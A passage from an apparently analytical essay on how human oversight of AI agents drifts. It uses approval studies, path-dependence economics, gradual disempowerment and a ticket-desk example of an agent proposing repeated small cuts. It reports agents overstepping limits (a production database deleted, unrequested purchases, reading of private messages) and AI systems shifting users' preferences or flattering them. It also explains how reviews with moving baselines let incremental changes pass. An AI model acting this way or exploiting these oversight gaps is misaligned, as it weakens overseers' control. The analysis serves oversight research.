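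Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 16 let users set boundaries on what it may reach. They say that "always allow" clicks and session-wide grants only widen those boundaries, and that no product offers a principled way to narrow them. They attribute the Replit agent's deletion of a production database to such a boundary, which let the agent write to live data during development work. Users can usually withdraw a permission by hand, but nothing prompts them to do so, and the agent asks for a new permission whenever it needs one.

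### Do people set firmer rules in advance?

One response is to have people decide, before an agent starts, what it may do. At that point they have no earlier approvals to stay consistent with and no queue of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, actions the assistant added without being asked, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

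One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the software should allow such actions, ask them each time or never allow them, and the software then followed those rules.

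The group that wrote its own rules let the most overreach through. Its 35 members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted for most decisions during the day, and they approved those prompts more often than the other groups did.

| Overreaching action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after a model's screening | Approved when the person's own rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
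| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

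The last column needs careful reading because the third group saw a prompt only where their rule said "ask". People who had ruled something out are missing from it, and those who remain may be more permissive. Yan therefore treats the comparison of approval rates as a conditional association, not as an effect of writing rules.

But that kind of selection cannot explain the whole difference. Of the third group's 245 overreaching actions, including those the software blocked because of a "never" rule, 148 (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Yan's adjusted estimate of the gap is 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap was 25 points among those who joined before. The third group's smaller difference from the second group was not statistically significant after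 correction for multiple comparisons.

Few of the overreaching actions went ahead under standing permission. Only 10 of the 140 rules were "allow" rules, and they let through 15 such actions, while a person approved 133 during the day. Yan's data don't show why the people who wrote rules approved actions so readily. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already been careful, so any action that reached them seemed to have passed a test. That would be a small case of an earlier decision making a later one easier, but nobody has tested this explanation.

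Before the day began, participants had also said how they would want the assistant to handle some of the same actions. Those answers are about the closest these experiments come to recording an advance verdict. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had said "never" about an overreaching action later got a prompt for it, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Just under half of the rule-writers approved such an action at least once.

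Participants took about 11 minutes on average for the whole study, including questionnaires, and nothing real was at stake, so some may have clicked through the simulated day. Some of the overreach was also harmless or even welcome, probably including calling the airport to check on a flight. Still, the experiment gives little reason to hope that writing rules first will stop drift unless the rules themselves settle whether an action is allowed. Every action in the simulated day that touched private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing else, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They could not have known that, and "ask" must have looked like the careful option.

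### Does a long run of approvals show trust?

A more favourable explanation is that people who approve more and check less may have learned that the agent does good work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' preliminary interviews, one person described checking an AI system's work until satisfied that it was good, then letting it work with less checking. Supervising reliable help closely wastes time, which is why most managers supervise a new employee less closely after a few months.

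Anthropic's logs seem to support this. Experienced users approved all actions automatically more often than newer users, but they also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may well be right, but users who no longer see prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people objected no more than before. The comparison also involves a selection effect, because users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the product enough to stay.

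The approval rate alone doesn't show how reliably the overseer refuses bad requests. If *h* is the share of requests that the overseer ought to refuse, *d* the chance that they refuse such a request, and *f* the chance that they refuse a good one by mistake, the approval rate is (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *d*), so different values of *d* can produce the same rate, depending on *h* and *f*.

Suppose 2% of requests are bad. An attentive overseer who catches all of them and wrongly refuses 1% of the good ones approves 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, of requests. An overseer who reads nothing and approves 97% of requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through nearly all the bad ones. Either kind of overseer could produce the approval rates reported for permission prompts in Claude Code, which Anthropic put at 97% when it made auto mode the default and Salerno and colleagues cite as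 93%.

Telling the two apart requires measuring *d*, which means mixing in requests that should be denied. Yan's study did this. People who answered every prompt allowed 94% of the actions the tasks required but only 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were certainly reading the prompts. But they were new to the assistant. The missing study would give the same people similar test requests after a week, a month and six months of real use. If people have come to trust the agent for good reasons, they should approve routine requests faster while still rejecting the test requests. If the cause is fatigue or habit, they would approve more of both.

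Other data would help to separate the causes:

- **Rest.** Tiredness should build up during a day and fade overnight. Trust should survive a night's sleep, and so should habit or lost skill.
- **A different agent.** Trust in one agent gives no reason to approve the requests of an untested replacement. A manager who approves those just as quickly is showing a habit of approving.
- **News of results.** Trust should depend on learning how earlier approvals turned out, and fatigue only on their number. An employer could randomly give some approvers regular reports on results and others none, and compare how both groups respond.
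- **A visible mistake.** If an agent's failure lowers trust, the caution should last until there is enough new evidence of reliability. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment it seemed to vanish after one correct task, which looks more like a lapse of attention than a considered change of mind, if the result holds up.

Developers are working on software that learns from past approvals when to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" should not, by themselves, count as evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically. Yan is more hopeful and suggests that the software could notice a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one recipient, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The rule's narrowness is a stronger safeguard than the confirmation, since a person who has stopped reading prompts may not read the confirmation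 prompt either. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could train agents on the approvals of people who were no longer paying attention, which would reinforce poor oversight.

Even fully earned trust in an agent gives limited support for approving its next cut. If all 14 cuts had turned out harmless, and each were an independent test of the agent's judgement, that record would still be consistent with a harm rate of up to about 19% per cut at the usual 95% confidence level. The cuts also aren't independent tests of the same thing. Finding that customers don't mind a 20-day limit is some evidence about limits of 20 days or longer, but much weaker evidence about whether they would mind a 4-day limit.

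## Path dependence and the loss of better options

Suppose the support manager isn't swayed by habit, fatigue or self-justification, reads every request carefully and always approves the best option on offer. By the induction argument, the manager won't end up below the starting point. But the outcome can still be far from the best one available, because each approval can change what the next options are worth.

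Suppose the agent can draft replies with either of two tools, and each month it asks the manager to approve one for that month. Tool A saves the staff 10 hours in its first month, plus one hour for each month it has already been used. Tool B saves 8 hours in its first month, plus three hours for each month it has already been used, because it learns more from the desk's own tickets.

In the first month, tool A would save 10 hours and tool B would save 8, so the manager approves tool A. In the second month, tool A would save 11 hours and tool B, still unused, would save 8. By the tenth month, tool A would save 19 hours and tool B would still save 8. The manager picks the better option for the month all ten times and saves 10 + 11 + … + 19 = 145 hours. Using tool B for all ten months would have saved 8 + 11 + … + 35 = 215 hours.

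Whether this counts as incremental drift depends on how someone would have put the question at the start. A manager might well have accepted 145 hours if asked about that figure alone, but would have refused if shown it beside 215.

The chance to correct the choice also runs out, although nobody has removed tool B.

| Months of tool A before switching to tool B for good | Hours saved over ten months |
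|---|---|
| 0 | 215 |
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 169 |
| 3 | 152 |
| 4 | 139 |
| Never switches | 145 |

After three months of using tool A, switching to tool B is still worthwhile. After four months, a manager who only then learns how fast tool B improves should keep using tool A for the remaining months.

An overseer who considered future months would refuse tool A immediately. Approving it for even one month limits the achievable total to 190 hours, 25 fewer than starting with tool B. MONA requires overseers to give this kind of forward-looking approval. But the manager can make this calculation only by knowing that tool B gains three hours a month. Ten months of using tool A provide no evidence of that, so someone has to try tool B while it still looks worse.

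### Increasing returns

The example is a small version of a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call *increasing returns*. A technology may improve because its makers learn from experience, or because users benefit from having the same equipment as everyone else.

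Puffert's *Path Dependence* reprints an example from Arthur in which adopters arrive one after another and each takes whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. Technology A's payoff is 10 for the first adopter and rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of A. Technology B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten of B. The payoffs would be equal after 30 adoptions each, and after 90, B's would be 31 and A's only 19. But the first adopter takes A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, and no one ever adopts B.

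Diminishing returns prevent this. If a popular option becomes more expensive, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out, later adopters turn to the alternative.

In another version, half of the adopters prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Once either technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it, so the early arrivals determine which technology wins. In the same way, a few early months of tickets that suit tool A could lead the ticket desk to settle on it. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to reverse such an outcome. An extra two hours a month would have made tool B equal to tool A at the start, but by the tenth month it would take eleven.

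Each of Arthur's adopters collects only one payoff, so the first was right, from a selfish point of view, to take A. The manager, by contrast, collects all ten payoffs and so has every reason to care about the total. Arthur (1983) had already noted, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that always taking the best option at hand need not produce the highest total.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized Arthur on similar grounds, arguing that people who foresee the better outcome and can coordinate will usually reach it. The owner of technology B, for example, could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. This criticism applies more strongly to a single overseer, who decides for all ten months and doesn't need to make a deal with anyone. Such an overseer can still stay on the worse path if they lack foresight or their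 boss counts only this month's hours.

Defenders of path dependence reply that people usually lack foresight. Puffert points out that in the historical cases they cite, people typically could not fully foresee how the alternatives would develop. The same seems true of someone choosing between AI tools that change every few months.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought the machines trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout offices had. In his account, this shut out the Dvorak layout of the 1930s, which experiments had found to be faster.

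Liebowitz and Margolis showed that those experiments were dubious. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at most at 2% to 6%, and argued that retraining typists could never recover its cost. Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but agrees that switching would cost more than it would gain.

Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was not an accident. In early typewriters, the metal bars that printed the letters tended to jam when two neighbouring bars moved in quick succession. QWERTY put letters that seldom occur together in English on neighbouring bars. Typing the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would move neighbouring bars one after the other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout.

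This is strong evidence that QWERTY was a good choice for the typewriters of the 1870s, but much weaker evidence that it is a good choice for keyboards that can't jam, though Galbraith and Kay also suggest reasons other than path dependence for the layout's survival. A sensible decision can outlast the conditions that made it sensible, which is also path dependence. An overseer may be more likely to encounter this than a choice that was bad from the start. For example, the manager might approve a short ticket limit during a staff shortage and find it still in force two years after the desk has filled the vacancies.

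British coal wagons are a stronger case of an inferior arrangement that lasted. Collieries owned many of the small wagons that the railways hauled, and the railways would have saved little from larger ones until most of the old wagons had gone. According to research that Puffert cites, larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%, yet the small ones stayed until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. The research also found that few customers benefited from the small wagons, which an earlier historian had defended as convenient for them.

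### Costly to undo, or impossible

Returning to an earlier arrangement often takes time or money, which economists call a *switching cost*. If moving the desk to tool B takes 20 hours of retraining, switching after three months is no longer worthwhile, since it gives 152 − 20 = 132 hours against 145 for staying. The manager's last chance to gain by switching comes a month earlier. Spain's railways use a wider gauge than most of Europe's and have kept it because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

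If switching costs are high enough, a manager can accept an outcome today that they would have rejected in advance, even though their standards haven't changed. A manager who would have refused a two-day limit at the start may now be right to keep it, because reversing it means hiring and training people again. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this outcome efficient, given the cost of leaving it. That judgment is a good guide to what the manager should do today, but a poor guide to whether the earlier approvals were wise.

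Some steps permanently remove an option. Suppose the agent asks to delete the desk's archive of old tickets, which would save 5 hours of upkeep, and tool B needs that archive to learn from. If there is a 10% chance that the desk will want tool B later, and tool B would save 70 hours more than tool A, deleting the archive loses 7 hours on average. A manager who considers only the archive's current use would approve the deletion.

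Deletions are at least visible, and a filter that looks for irreversible actions, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, might well stop this one. A tenth month of tool A would not meet that criterion, since the manager can always go back to tool B, although switching back becomes a little harder each month. Any later review is useful only if the desk can still restore what the review finds missing.

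### Approvals that weaken the overseer

Other approvals leave every option in place but make the overseer worse at choosing among them. Stopping the customer survey, as in the MONA example, leaves the 30-day limit available but hides the complaints. If the experienced staff leave because a shorter queue requires fewer people, nobody left on the desk can explain what slow customers needed.

Someone who has lost a source of information may not notice, whereas a manager can ask for a quotation for a switching cost and knows that an archive they deleted is gone.

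Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on what they want, and governments need people who work and pay taxes. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to labour for more than a century.

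If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply than people, companies and states stop depending on people's work. Households no longer get most of their income from wages, and strikes no longer threaten employers. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, so each decision to hand over more work can make sense for whoever makes it. Companies that have grown rich on AI can also spend money on changing the laws and opinions that might have protected human jobs.

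None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could keep losing influence while output and living standards rise, which would hide the loss. They describe a worse version in which people can no longer afford land or energy because AI businesses outbid them. The loss of influence could become effectively irreversible because people would no longer have the means to undo it. Kulveit and colleagues also say that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

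This is analogous to the ticket desk rather than a larger instance of it, because no overseer approves the whole change. It more closely resembles Kahn's railway, where many people each decided a small part. A company doesn't preserve the old economy by refusing to hand over work.

One objection is that people would notice and act together. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the pressures in one system undermine the defences in the others, so a government trying to protect workers would face companies with growing political influence. That would make coordination hard, but it could still succeed, particularly if the change takes decades and people can use capable AI systems to understand what is happening.

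People could also live on something other than wages if governments redistributed the profits of AI or citizens owned shares in the companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people prosperous, but they expect people's part in economic decisions to shrink anyway. The main question is whether citizens keep their political influence when the state no longer needs their labour. Several oil-rich states give their citizens little say, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can last for a while after a state stops depending on its citizens' labour, at least when other countries still depend on human work.

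*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this family of scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes implicitly. This counts against treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but does less damage to the conditional claim that people would lose influence *if* AI replaced most human labour. Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives because no society has yet gone through such a change.

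### Evidence from agents' own work

Researchers have measured how AI agents drift as their earlier steps affect their later ones. None of these studies includes a person who approves each step, so they cannot show whether human approval would prevent or speed up the drift.

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 attempts by 22 language models, each of which tried 108 tasks three times in software such as calendars, shops and databases. Lee concentrated on the 515 cases in which the same model succeeded at a task on one try and failed on another, because neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. Lee defined the usual route for each task as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful attempts.

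Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls, a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside the usual route if the previous call had, against a baseline of 18.1%. The difference was somewhat larger in attempts that failed. Lee interprets this as drift in which each departure makes another more likely. But the data are observational, and a missing file or a broken tool can require several unusual calls in a row without the first causing the second. Attempts that left the route earlier were no more likely to fail, so agents can evidently recover from a single departure.

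Coding benchmarks show the effect of earlier work more directly, because the agents have to build on their own code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten agents this way in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

Each agent received chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real software projects. Each request started a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether its earlier work was right. The agents completed 95% of individual requests on average, but only 51% of the chains.

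Independent failures alone would explain most of that fall. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, about 36% (0.95²⁰) of 20-request chains would have no failures, and 39% actually had none. The better evidence of path dependence comes from giving agents the same request with different starting code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that already contained an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' code. When they built on their own earlier code, and hidden tests had confirmed that it was correct, they did almost as well as on the developers' code.

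Cuadron and Gupta also tried giving the agent one chance to repair each failed request, telling it only that verification had failed. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, though more chains had a test break along the way. The failure message came from tests written by people who knew what the code should do. When models judged finished code themselves, they were right 53% of the time.

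An agent can also write code that passes the current tests but makes later ones harder to pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew over 196 checkpoints. One problem first asks for a program that searches Python code, then adds JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. Writing the first version for Python alone is the quickest way to meet the first request, but the agent has to rewrite much of it later. The choice is like the one between tool A and tool B, because a flexible design takes extra work at first, just as tool B is slow at first.

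No agent solved any problem from beginning to end, and the best agent passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. In 77% of runs, the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions. The same happened, more slowly, in 53% of 473 GitHub projects. The comparison slightly favors the human projects, because many were mature when the sampled changes began, while the agents started from nothing.

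Other benchmarks use the same design. In *SWE-CI* (2026), each round's instructions come from comparing the agent's current code with a fixed target, so earlier changes affect later rounds. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents work through dependent stages of real projects, and Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

Orlanski and colleagues also tested two remedies an overseer might ask for: instructions to avoid bloated code and a requirement to write a plan before coding. Both produced cleaner code at the start, but mostly didn't slow the decline in quality. At each checkpoint, the agent had only the current requirements and its existing code, so its plan could not allow for languages that nobody had mentioned yet. A person approving that plan with the same information would have had the same difficulty.

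## Whether the earlier or the later judgement should count

Calling the two-day limit a failure of oversight assumes that the manager's first judgement should count over the later one, but the first may have been a guess that experience has since corrected. If overseers rejected every result that would have shocked them at the start, small trials could never change their minds about anything major.

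Many reforms have a similar history. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette argues in *Living on a Slippery Slope* (2005) that people came to accept that black and white citizens are equal, and that women should vote, only by small steps. When he was growing up in Nashville, racists warned that small changes to the rules on buses and water fountains would end in interracial marriage. They were right that small changes can lead to large ones, but wrong to think the large ones would be bad.

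The later judgement draws on experience, but the manager formed the earlier one before the process could influence it. If the manager now likes the two-day limit, that is partly because the agent chose which cuts to propose and when.

Successful reforms don't settle whether the earlier or the later judgement should count, because we judge them after the change. LaFollette also discusses the claim that the Nazis won support for genocide by increasing their mistreatment of Jews a little at a time. He doesn't count this as a slippery slope, since the first step was already wrong, but the people who came to accept the later steps had changed their minds too. People's approval of the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the change was an improvement. The arguments for votes for women also hold for someone who never lived through the steps towards them, which is better evidence.

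### Sour grapes and transformative experiences

The philosopher Jon Elster studied one way a process can corrupt the later judgement. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, and he asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good social choice if their circumstances have shaped those wants. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thought the change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less.

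Suppose the company has cut the support staff, so a 30-day limit is no longer possible, and the manager begins to say that slow customers were never serious, though nothing about the customers has changed. One way to check why the manager's view changed is to ask what the manager would want if the company restored the staff. If the manager would want 30 days again, the manager had adapted to what was available. If not, the manager may have learned something, or may just have got used to the short limit.

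This kind of adaptation can't explain the early cuts, because the 30-day limit was still achievable and the manager had no frustrated wish to give up.

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* casts doubt on the earlier judgement instead. Paul, a philosopher, argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known everyday example is having a first child. People without children can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and the preferences they use to decide may change once they are parents. Their earlier judgement is uninformed, but their later approval comes from someone the experience has changed. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they will become.

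The ticket limit hardly belongs in this class. The manager can find out how many customers reply late without changing as a person, for instance by trying a short limit on a tenth of the tickets. Someone who lets an agent handle all their correspondence with friends for a year is closer to Paul's case, because they may come to value those friendships differently.

### Fear of change and evidence of a mechanism

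A manager who refused the first cut for fear of the fourteenth would be making a slippery-slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as a decision A, which you may like, making it materially more likely that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. He leaves aside cases where you come to support B yourself, though he thinks parts of his analysis may apply to them. An overseer of an AI agent faces both dangers, because the overseer's own view may change or a successor with a different view may take over halfway.

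Volokh asks how A would lead to B. For example, registering guns might make confiscation more likely by changing what people think of gun ownership, by discouraging people from buying guns and so shrinking the group that would resist, or by letting the government know where the guns are. People can check each of these claims separately.

He admits that changed attitudes may be an improvement. People who oppose a broad market in human organs may accept it after seeing a limited one work, which some will call learning and others desensitization. He would welcome such a slope if we have reason to doubt our view that B is bad and are fairly confident that whatever persuades the others will persuade us too. For a manager worried about their own future views, the second condition is always met, because the later manager is the same person. The manager needs to ask whether they would be persuaded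 for good reasons.

Volokh also describes how experience can mislead. People tend to credit a change with any good result that follows it and notice quick, countable benefits more than scattered costs. The ticket manager sees the queue shrink every morning, but a customer who gives up and buys elsewhere never appears on the dashboard. The people who evaluate a policy are often those who backed it, as when the agent reports on its own proposals. Volokh suggests that opponents of B demand a sound method of evaluation while A is still under debate. People may also assume that a rule is probably justified because it exists, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of part of the article. For example, a manager may think 16 days must be reasonable because it is the current limit, without having learned anything about customers.

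LaFollette replies that Volokh's definition of a slippery slope argument is too broad, because it covers every argument from bad consequences. He reserves the term for cases in which a permissible action probably leads to an immoral result through a series of small, similar steps, and he thinks even these arguments are best avoided. A counsellor who tells an alcoholic not to take one drink is giving good advice because of what happened after earlier single drinks. Without such evidence, the same reasoning could forbid parents an evening out, in case they end up mortgaging their children's education to pay for a world cruise. LaFollette argues that anyone who has the evidence can present it directly, and that making the argument without it plays on a fear of change.

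He is right about the burden of proof, and anyone who warns of drift will find it hard to meet, since the best-known experiments on gradually eroding standards are no longer reliable. But LaFollette also separates slippery slopes from cumulative effects. One person walking on the grass does no harm, but 10,000 people ruin it, whether or not the first walker tempts the others. If each cut shuts out a few more customers, 14 cuts shut out many, and a manager can refuse a cut for that reason without assuming that approving it would make them more likely to approve the next.

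How much a real slope matters depends on how likely each slip is, which the survey article *Slippery Slope Arguments* treats as central to the strength of a slippery slope argument. Suppose that after the first cut, the manager has a 95% chance of approving each later one, and that any refusal ends the series. The chance of reaching two days is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. At 80% per cut, it is about 5%.

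Even when a slippery slope does occur, the result may not be a mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes an official of the Princeton health commission who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places, and that the commission's concern was minors' access to cigarette machines. The commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. The order of events doesn't prove that the first rule caused the second, and many people now consider such bans an improvement. Volokh (2005) took seriously the risk that same-sex marriage would make legal polygamy more likely, and still supported same-sex marriage.

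### When an AI system changes the preferences that judge it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function rates what the agent does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a family of functions R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′). θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods, and R_θ gives the rating a person in that state assigns to an action *a* that leads from situation *s* to situation *s*′. The agent's action can affect the next θ as well as the next situation, so it can change the standard by which the person rates actions.

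In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over ten rounds, leaving Bob alone scores 10 × 10 = 100, while showing him theories every time scores −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time, will therefore convert him. The original Bob wants the system never to show him the theories and the converted Bob wants it always to, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

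Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose ratings should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | At the ticket desk | The weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The present self, at each moment | Each cut answers to the manager's standard that day | Rewards an agent for making the manager easier to please |
| The final self | The manager who has come to accept 2 days judges the whole series | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
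| The initial self | The first-day manager judges every cut | Locks in the first opinion, however unhappy the later manager is |
| The self that would have developed without the AI | The manager as they would be after the same months without the agent | Gives up improvements in judgement that the agent could have brought |
| The present self, if the AI leaves the course of preferences unchanged | Only proposals that don't move the manager's standard count | Often allows nothing except inaction |
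| The present self, for the next step only | The agent looks no further than the next cut | Makes the agent less capable and can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One self chosen as the right one | For example, the manager after a careful study of late replies | Somebody has to choose that self |
| Every self the person could become | Only cuts that all these managers prefer to having no agent | Often allows nothing except inaction |

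Chatbots are usually trained on ratings that people give after reading the answers, which resembles the final-self rule. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter users.

The initial-self rule can reward a system for changing people, though it seems safe because it ignores any change the system brings about. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, but it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this wish encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, and the system keeps him at it because his initial self would have wanted that.

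Their most troubling example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she is glad of them, and wants them even for times when she will be tired again. Her ratings are numerically the same as Bob's. Many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on the ratings and how actions change them can handle both cases. Carroll and colleagues grant that a fuller description might tell the two apart, but they doubt that anyone could supply everything relevant in practice. Their model also doesn't let Bob or Diana directly rate a change in their own preferences, so any test that separates the two has to take into account how the change came about.

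### Three tests at the ticket desk

One such test is whether the overseer would accept the process after hearing it described. The manager might hear on the first day, "You will approve 14 small cuts, each with a chart of the shrinking queue, and end up content with two days." Most managers would object, but they might be happy with a plan to run 14 trials, count the late replies after each one and stop if customers suffered. The test is good at exposing a process that works only while the overseer doesn't understand it.

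Both descriptions could be true of the same few months, though, so the answer depends on who writes the description. It also depends on who hears it, because Bob would approve of his conversion once he had been converted. If the process is transformative in Paul's sense, Bob on the first day cannot fully understand the description.

Another test is for the manager to show the evidence to a colleague who hasn't lived through the cuts. If the colleague also concludes that two days is enough, the manager's change of mind seems to come from new information rather than mere exposure.

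However, the evidence itself may come from the process. Suppose that under the 30-day limit, 50 of every 1,000 silent customers replied after day 16. Once the limit is 16 days, the desk's report will show no replies after day 16, because those tickets have closed. The manager and the colleague could both wrongly conclude that nobody replies late. The test can also reject real learning that is hard to put on paper. In Shankar and colleagues' study, for example, a developer found it hard to know the right criterion before seeing the outputs. Finally, ten harmless cuts both inform the manager about customers and expose the manager to short limits, so the manager may be unable to say which of the two was persuasive.

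The remaining test is whether the earlier and later selves would agree. If the first-day manager would have accepted any limit down to 20 days, and the later manager is content with anything down to 2, the lowest limit they agree on is 20. An agent can't pass this test by winning over only the later manager, because the earlier one must also agree. The test also protects people such as Derek from wishes they will come to regret, which the advance verdict alone does not.

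The veto also blocks every reform that people reject at first and approve of only later. Carroll and colleagues' stricter version, the last rule in the table, requires every self the person could become to rate the agent's behaviour at least as highly as having no agent. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only doing nothing passes. But doing nothing isn't neutral if the desk is losing staff every month. The earlier and later selves can also agree on a limit that is bad for customers, whose judgements the test doesn't count.

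When the tests disagree, the overseer can compare the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If the manager wrongly keeps a longer limit, the queue stays long for a while, but late replies keep arriving and may show that the first opinion was too cautious. If the manager wrongly accepts two days, the replies that would reveal the mistake stop coming in. That is a reason to keep to the earlier judgement until evidence from before the cuts, or from a sample of tickets kept on the old limit, shows it was wrong. The same reasoning is a much weaker defence of an unjust arrangement, such as denying women the vote, because the arrangement harms people while others wait for evidence.

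## Reviewing the cumulative result against the starting point

Nobody at the ticket desk checks the current limit against the original 30 days, so the manager's earlier and later judgements are never compared. A *cumulative review* is a periodic check of the total change rather than the latest step. To set one up, an overseer has to decide what to measure, which earlier state to compare it with, how often to check, and what to do if the result is unacceptable.

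Suppose the support manager reviews the closing limit after every five approvals and allows a change of up to 12 days, while the agent keeps cutting two days at a time. Whether the limit passes review then depends on the baseline, the earlier limit the manager compares it with.

| Review | Limit | Change since the last review | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 approvals | 20 days | 10 days, passes | 10 days, passes |
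| After 10 approvals | 10 days | 10 days, passes | 20 days, fails |

A manager who reviews after every five two-day cuts, and measures only from the last review, will see a total cut of 10 days each time and never object. The manager is still comparing each result with the previous one instead of the starting point, but in steps of 10 days rather than two. A chain of medical devices can pass review in the same way, with each device compared only with an earlier one.

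Reviewing more often doesn't help if the baseline moves. It makes the review easier to pass.

| Reviews happen every | Measured from the last review | Measured from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 approval | Never fails | Fails at 16 days |
| 5 approvals | Never fails | Fails at 10 days |
| 6 approvals | Never fails | Fails at 6 days |
| 7 approvals | Fails at 16 days | Fails at 16 days |
| 14 approvals | Fails at 2 days | Fails at 2 days |

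Suppose an agent cuts a limit by *d* days at a time, with a review every *k* approvals that allows a reduction of up to *A* days. If each review compares the limit with its value at the last review, the cuts can pass indefinitely as long as *k* × *d* is no more than *A*. If each review compares it with the starting value, the limit can fall by at most *A* + *k* × *d* by the time a review fails. For cuts of 2 days and an allowance of 12, that maximum is 22 days with a review every five approvals and 14 days with a review after every approval.

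What the review measures also matters. The limit is easy to check on a settings page, but an agent could shorten the queue just as much by closing tickets for new reasons, and checking the limit would not reveal that. Counting the customers who never got an answer would reveal either change, although those figures take longer to collect.

The starting state may also be out of date, in which case the manager should move the baseline. A manager who sees the original figure of 30 days and decides that 20 is the new normal has judged the whole change. If the baseline moves automatically whenever a review passes, the manager never has to make that judgement.

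### Baselines in impact penalties

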